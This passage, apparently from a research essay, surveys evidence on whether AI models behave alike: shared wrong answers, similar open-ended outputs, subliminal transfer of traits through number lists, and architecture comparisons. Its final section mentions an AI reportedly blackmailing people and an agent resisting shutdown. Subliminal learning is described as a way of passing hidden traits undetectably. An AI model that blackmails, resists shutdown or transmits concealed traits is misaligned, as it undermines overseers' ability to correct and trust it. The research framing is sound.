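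Mazeika and colleagues found that large models had similar utilities, and suspected that shared sources might explain this. Models from different developers differ greatly in how much they cheat, so shared sources don't make models identical, but they could account for much of what the models have in common.

### Wrong answers in common

Accurate models often agree because they are right, so researchers look at whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often each pair of models chose the same option when both were wrong.

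| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Students who have never met make the same mistakes in exams for the same reason.

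Shared ancestry explains some of the agreement. When two of Meta's Llama models, one of which apparently builds on the other, both answered a question wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. For a Google model and a model from the company Writer, the rate was 99.87%, though Kim and colleagues know of no public statement connecting them. A researcher relying on published information would have counted these two as independent.

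After adjustment for other factors, models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and about 8 points more often if they had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more after these adjustments. The same was true of 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, whose ratings the researchers compared with human ones.

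Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each get half of a set of ten-option questions right. By chance, both would be right 25% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 2.8% of the time, for a total of 27.8% agreement. If they actually agree 35% of the time, their similarity is 0.1. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

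The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on two difficult benchmarks. The trend was steeper among models with instruction tuning, which is post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. This may be because developers use similar data for instruction tuning.

Convergence and common descent both predict this trend. Better models might be approaching the same way of solving problems, or the developers of the best models might use the most similar training data. Comparing models from different developers removes some of the similarity caused by shared ancestry, but not the effect of shared training text.

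Flawed questions could also contribute to the measured similarity. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, from one of the benchmarks that Goel and colleagues used, that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did on six others. Some of this agreement arose because the test was faulty. Faulty questions make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as it improves, so better models could seem to share more errors even if their real mistakes were no more alike.

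Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers and found that the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A developer who used such scores to train a new model could make it more like the judge without copying any of the judge's answers.

### How alike open-ended answers are

Requests with no correct answer avoid the problem of faulty answer keys. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 such requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They discuss 25 of the models in detail. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between embeddings, as Mazeika and colleagues did with lists of utilities.

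The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in descriptions of a collection of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear, but suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text generated by other models.

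These scores are less striking than they look. Jiang and colleagues compare them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. But answers to the same request, such as two descriptions of phone cases, will share a subject and a format even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines answers to the same request that express different ideas. These had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8, which the critique treats as the original study's main threshold. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more alike than answers with different ideas.

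The critics also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and about 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The models may have picked this up from human writing, since English speakers have long made the same comparison. Neither study collected answers from people, but Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people. In that study, models' answers on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. Learning from human text therefore can't be the whole explanation, and later training may narrow the range of answers further.

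### Traits that pass through unrelated numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger way for models to become alike, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
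3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts from the same base model but never receives the instruction about owls, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal, and it often names the owl.

Cloud and colleagues did not find this transfer between models that started from different random weights. They explain this by treating a network's weights as a point in space. Suppose the space has only two dimensions, the base model is at (0, 0), and making it love owls produces a teacher at (1, 0). A student that learns from the teacher's numbers might move from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.3). Most of this step is sideways, but it reduces the squared distance to the teacher from 1 to 0.9² + 0.3² = 0.9.

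*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that a small enough training step brings the student closer to the teacher whenever part of the step points toward the teacher. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, learning to imitate the teacher's outputs produces such a step if the two models started from the same weights. The guarantee doesn't cover a student with different starting weights, because the same weight change could affect it differently.

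Starting weights are a good example of small-scale detail. Developers choose them at random, and networks with different starting weights can become equally good at predicting text. Yet these weights can strongly affect whether a list of numbers leads a student to prefer owls, which anyone can observe by asking it a question. In a magnet near its critical point, by contrast, averaging removes the effect of most such details.

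Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much shared history the effect requires. They used small Pythia and OLMo models and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The first four rows below are for Pythia models.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student's preference exceeded every control's | Median increase in those runs, in percentage points |
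|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer is much stronger when the models share a base model, though it can occur without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the weaker transfer between different base models to signals that depend on one model's particular internal features.

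When Tang and colleagues also had students learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. But these probabilities include the ones for animal names, so the preference can pass to the student in a more obvious way. In one version of the experiment, transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one almost disappeared when the researchers excluded those names.

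The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, using a prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% with a prompt that identified it as Qwen. The researchers concluded that the effect depends on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute and restricts how the weights can change.

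Feng and colleagues agree that such restrictions strengthen the effect. After training on about 26,000 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, the most restricted student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for an unrestricted student. But unrestricted students also acquired the preference when given far more data, so LoRA isn't essential.

A defender of universality can fairly reply that a favorite animal may be like a fluid's critical temperature, which can vary within a class, but the defender then needs a reason to think that coherence and power-seeking are more like critical exponents. Subliminal learning also makes Galton's problem harder to solve, because two models could share a trait that one learned from the other's outputs, even if nobody could find the trait by reading those outputs.

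### The same text with different architectures

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested whether architecture matters by training three designs on the same text in the same order. The designs were a transformer, a modern recurrent network called RWKV, and Mamba, a state-space model that carries information forward in a running summary of the preceding text. They trained six models of each design, all with between 130 and 169 million parameters.

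From training step 80 of 4,000 onward, the models' predictions for individual words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between models with different architectures. Three simple properties explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close its meaning is to the context. Much of what these models share therefore seems to come from the statistics of the text.

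*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using more than 6,000 saved versions of models. It plotted each model's loss on ordinary text against its loss on test questions. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, but replacing a Llama transformer with Mamba hardly moved it. So if two models learn from the same data and predict ordinary text equally well, they should do about equally well on the tests, even if their architectures differ.

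Changing the training task can make a bigger difference. A diffusion language model learns to restore randomly hidden words rather than to predict the next word. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of each kind with the same transformer backbone and the same limited datasets. With 100 million tokens, the next-word models did best after 50 passes through the text and then got worse. The diffusion models were still improving at 500 passes and reached a lower loss.

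Even this difference may not be fundamental. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to randomly removing words during training and reports that next-word models can match it with suitable regularization.

The models' outputs can differ more than their losses suggest. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained a small next-word model and a small diffusion model on the same children's stories, then generated 1,000 stories from each. Only 3.3% of the next-word model's stories had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% of the diffusion model's. Almost all of the next-word model's stories began with "Once". But other measures of variety differed little. Vicentino also generated the stories differently, applying a repetition penalty only to the diffusion model, and trained each model only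 once.

A model can keep much of its ancestor's internal structure after being trained on a different task. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) examines Dream-7B, a diffusion model whose developers started from the next-word model Qwen2.5. Dream-7B's representations still changed from layer to layer in much the same way as Qwen2.5's. LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, had a different pattern, with early layers that changed the representations very little. LLaDA kept more than 90% of its performance on average when six of its layers were skipped, whereas Qwen2.5 deteriorated badly with fewer skipped. The models' training data also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of ancestry.

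A comparison of finished models is harder to interpret. Goel, Strüber and colleagues compared the mistakes of two Falcon3 models, one a Mamba model and the other a transformer, with those of transformers from other developers.

| Pair | Similarity before instruction tuning | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
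| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |

They suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The first column fits this, since the two Falcon models were the most similar pair. But after instruction tuning, the most similar pair was the two transformers, which came from different developers. Both before and after tuning, Llama was less similar to the Mamba model than to the Falcon transformer. Architecture could be part of the reason, though three models are too few to be sure.

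These comparisons measured word probabilities, loss, test scores, the variety of generated text, internal representations and shared mistakes, but not coherence or power-seeking.

The studies that trained different architectures on the same text support the universality reply's claim that architecture often matters little, at least for prediction. But if models behave alike because they were trained on the same text, we have no reason to expect an expected-utility maximizer, which wasn't trained on any, to behave like them. Shared text would then be a relevant variable, and the universality class might consist of systems that learn from human writing.

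### Agents that learn without human text

Some AI systems learn entirely from reward and read nothing, so their resemblance to people or to language models can't come from human writing. In this respect they are closer to the octopus in the biologists' example. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and came to favor several common human openings without having seen a human game. The apparent convergence is in knowledge of which moves win. AlphaZero had a fixed goal, and the rules gave it no way to seek power outside the game.

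The CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin to the end of the level, is more relevant to coherence. It learned only from rewards, so an agent can consistently pursue an unintended goal without learning to do so from human writing. But neither example measures power-seeking or tests whether agents with other architectures would behave the same way.

Such agents could provide evidence that language models can't. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude blackmailed people partly because it was acting as an AI in a story would. That wouldn't explain why an agent that had never encountered such a story resisted shutdown. The agent's training still could, for instance if the game rewarded it for every minute it survived.
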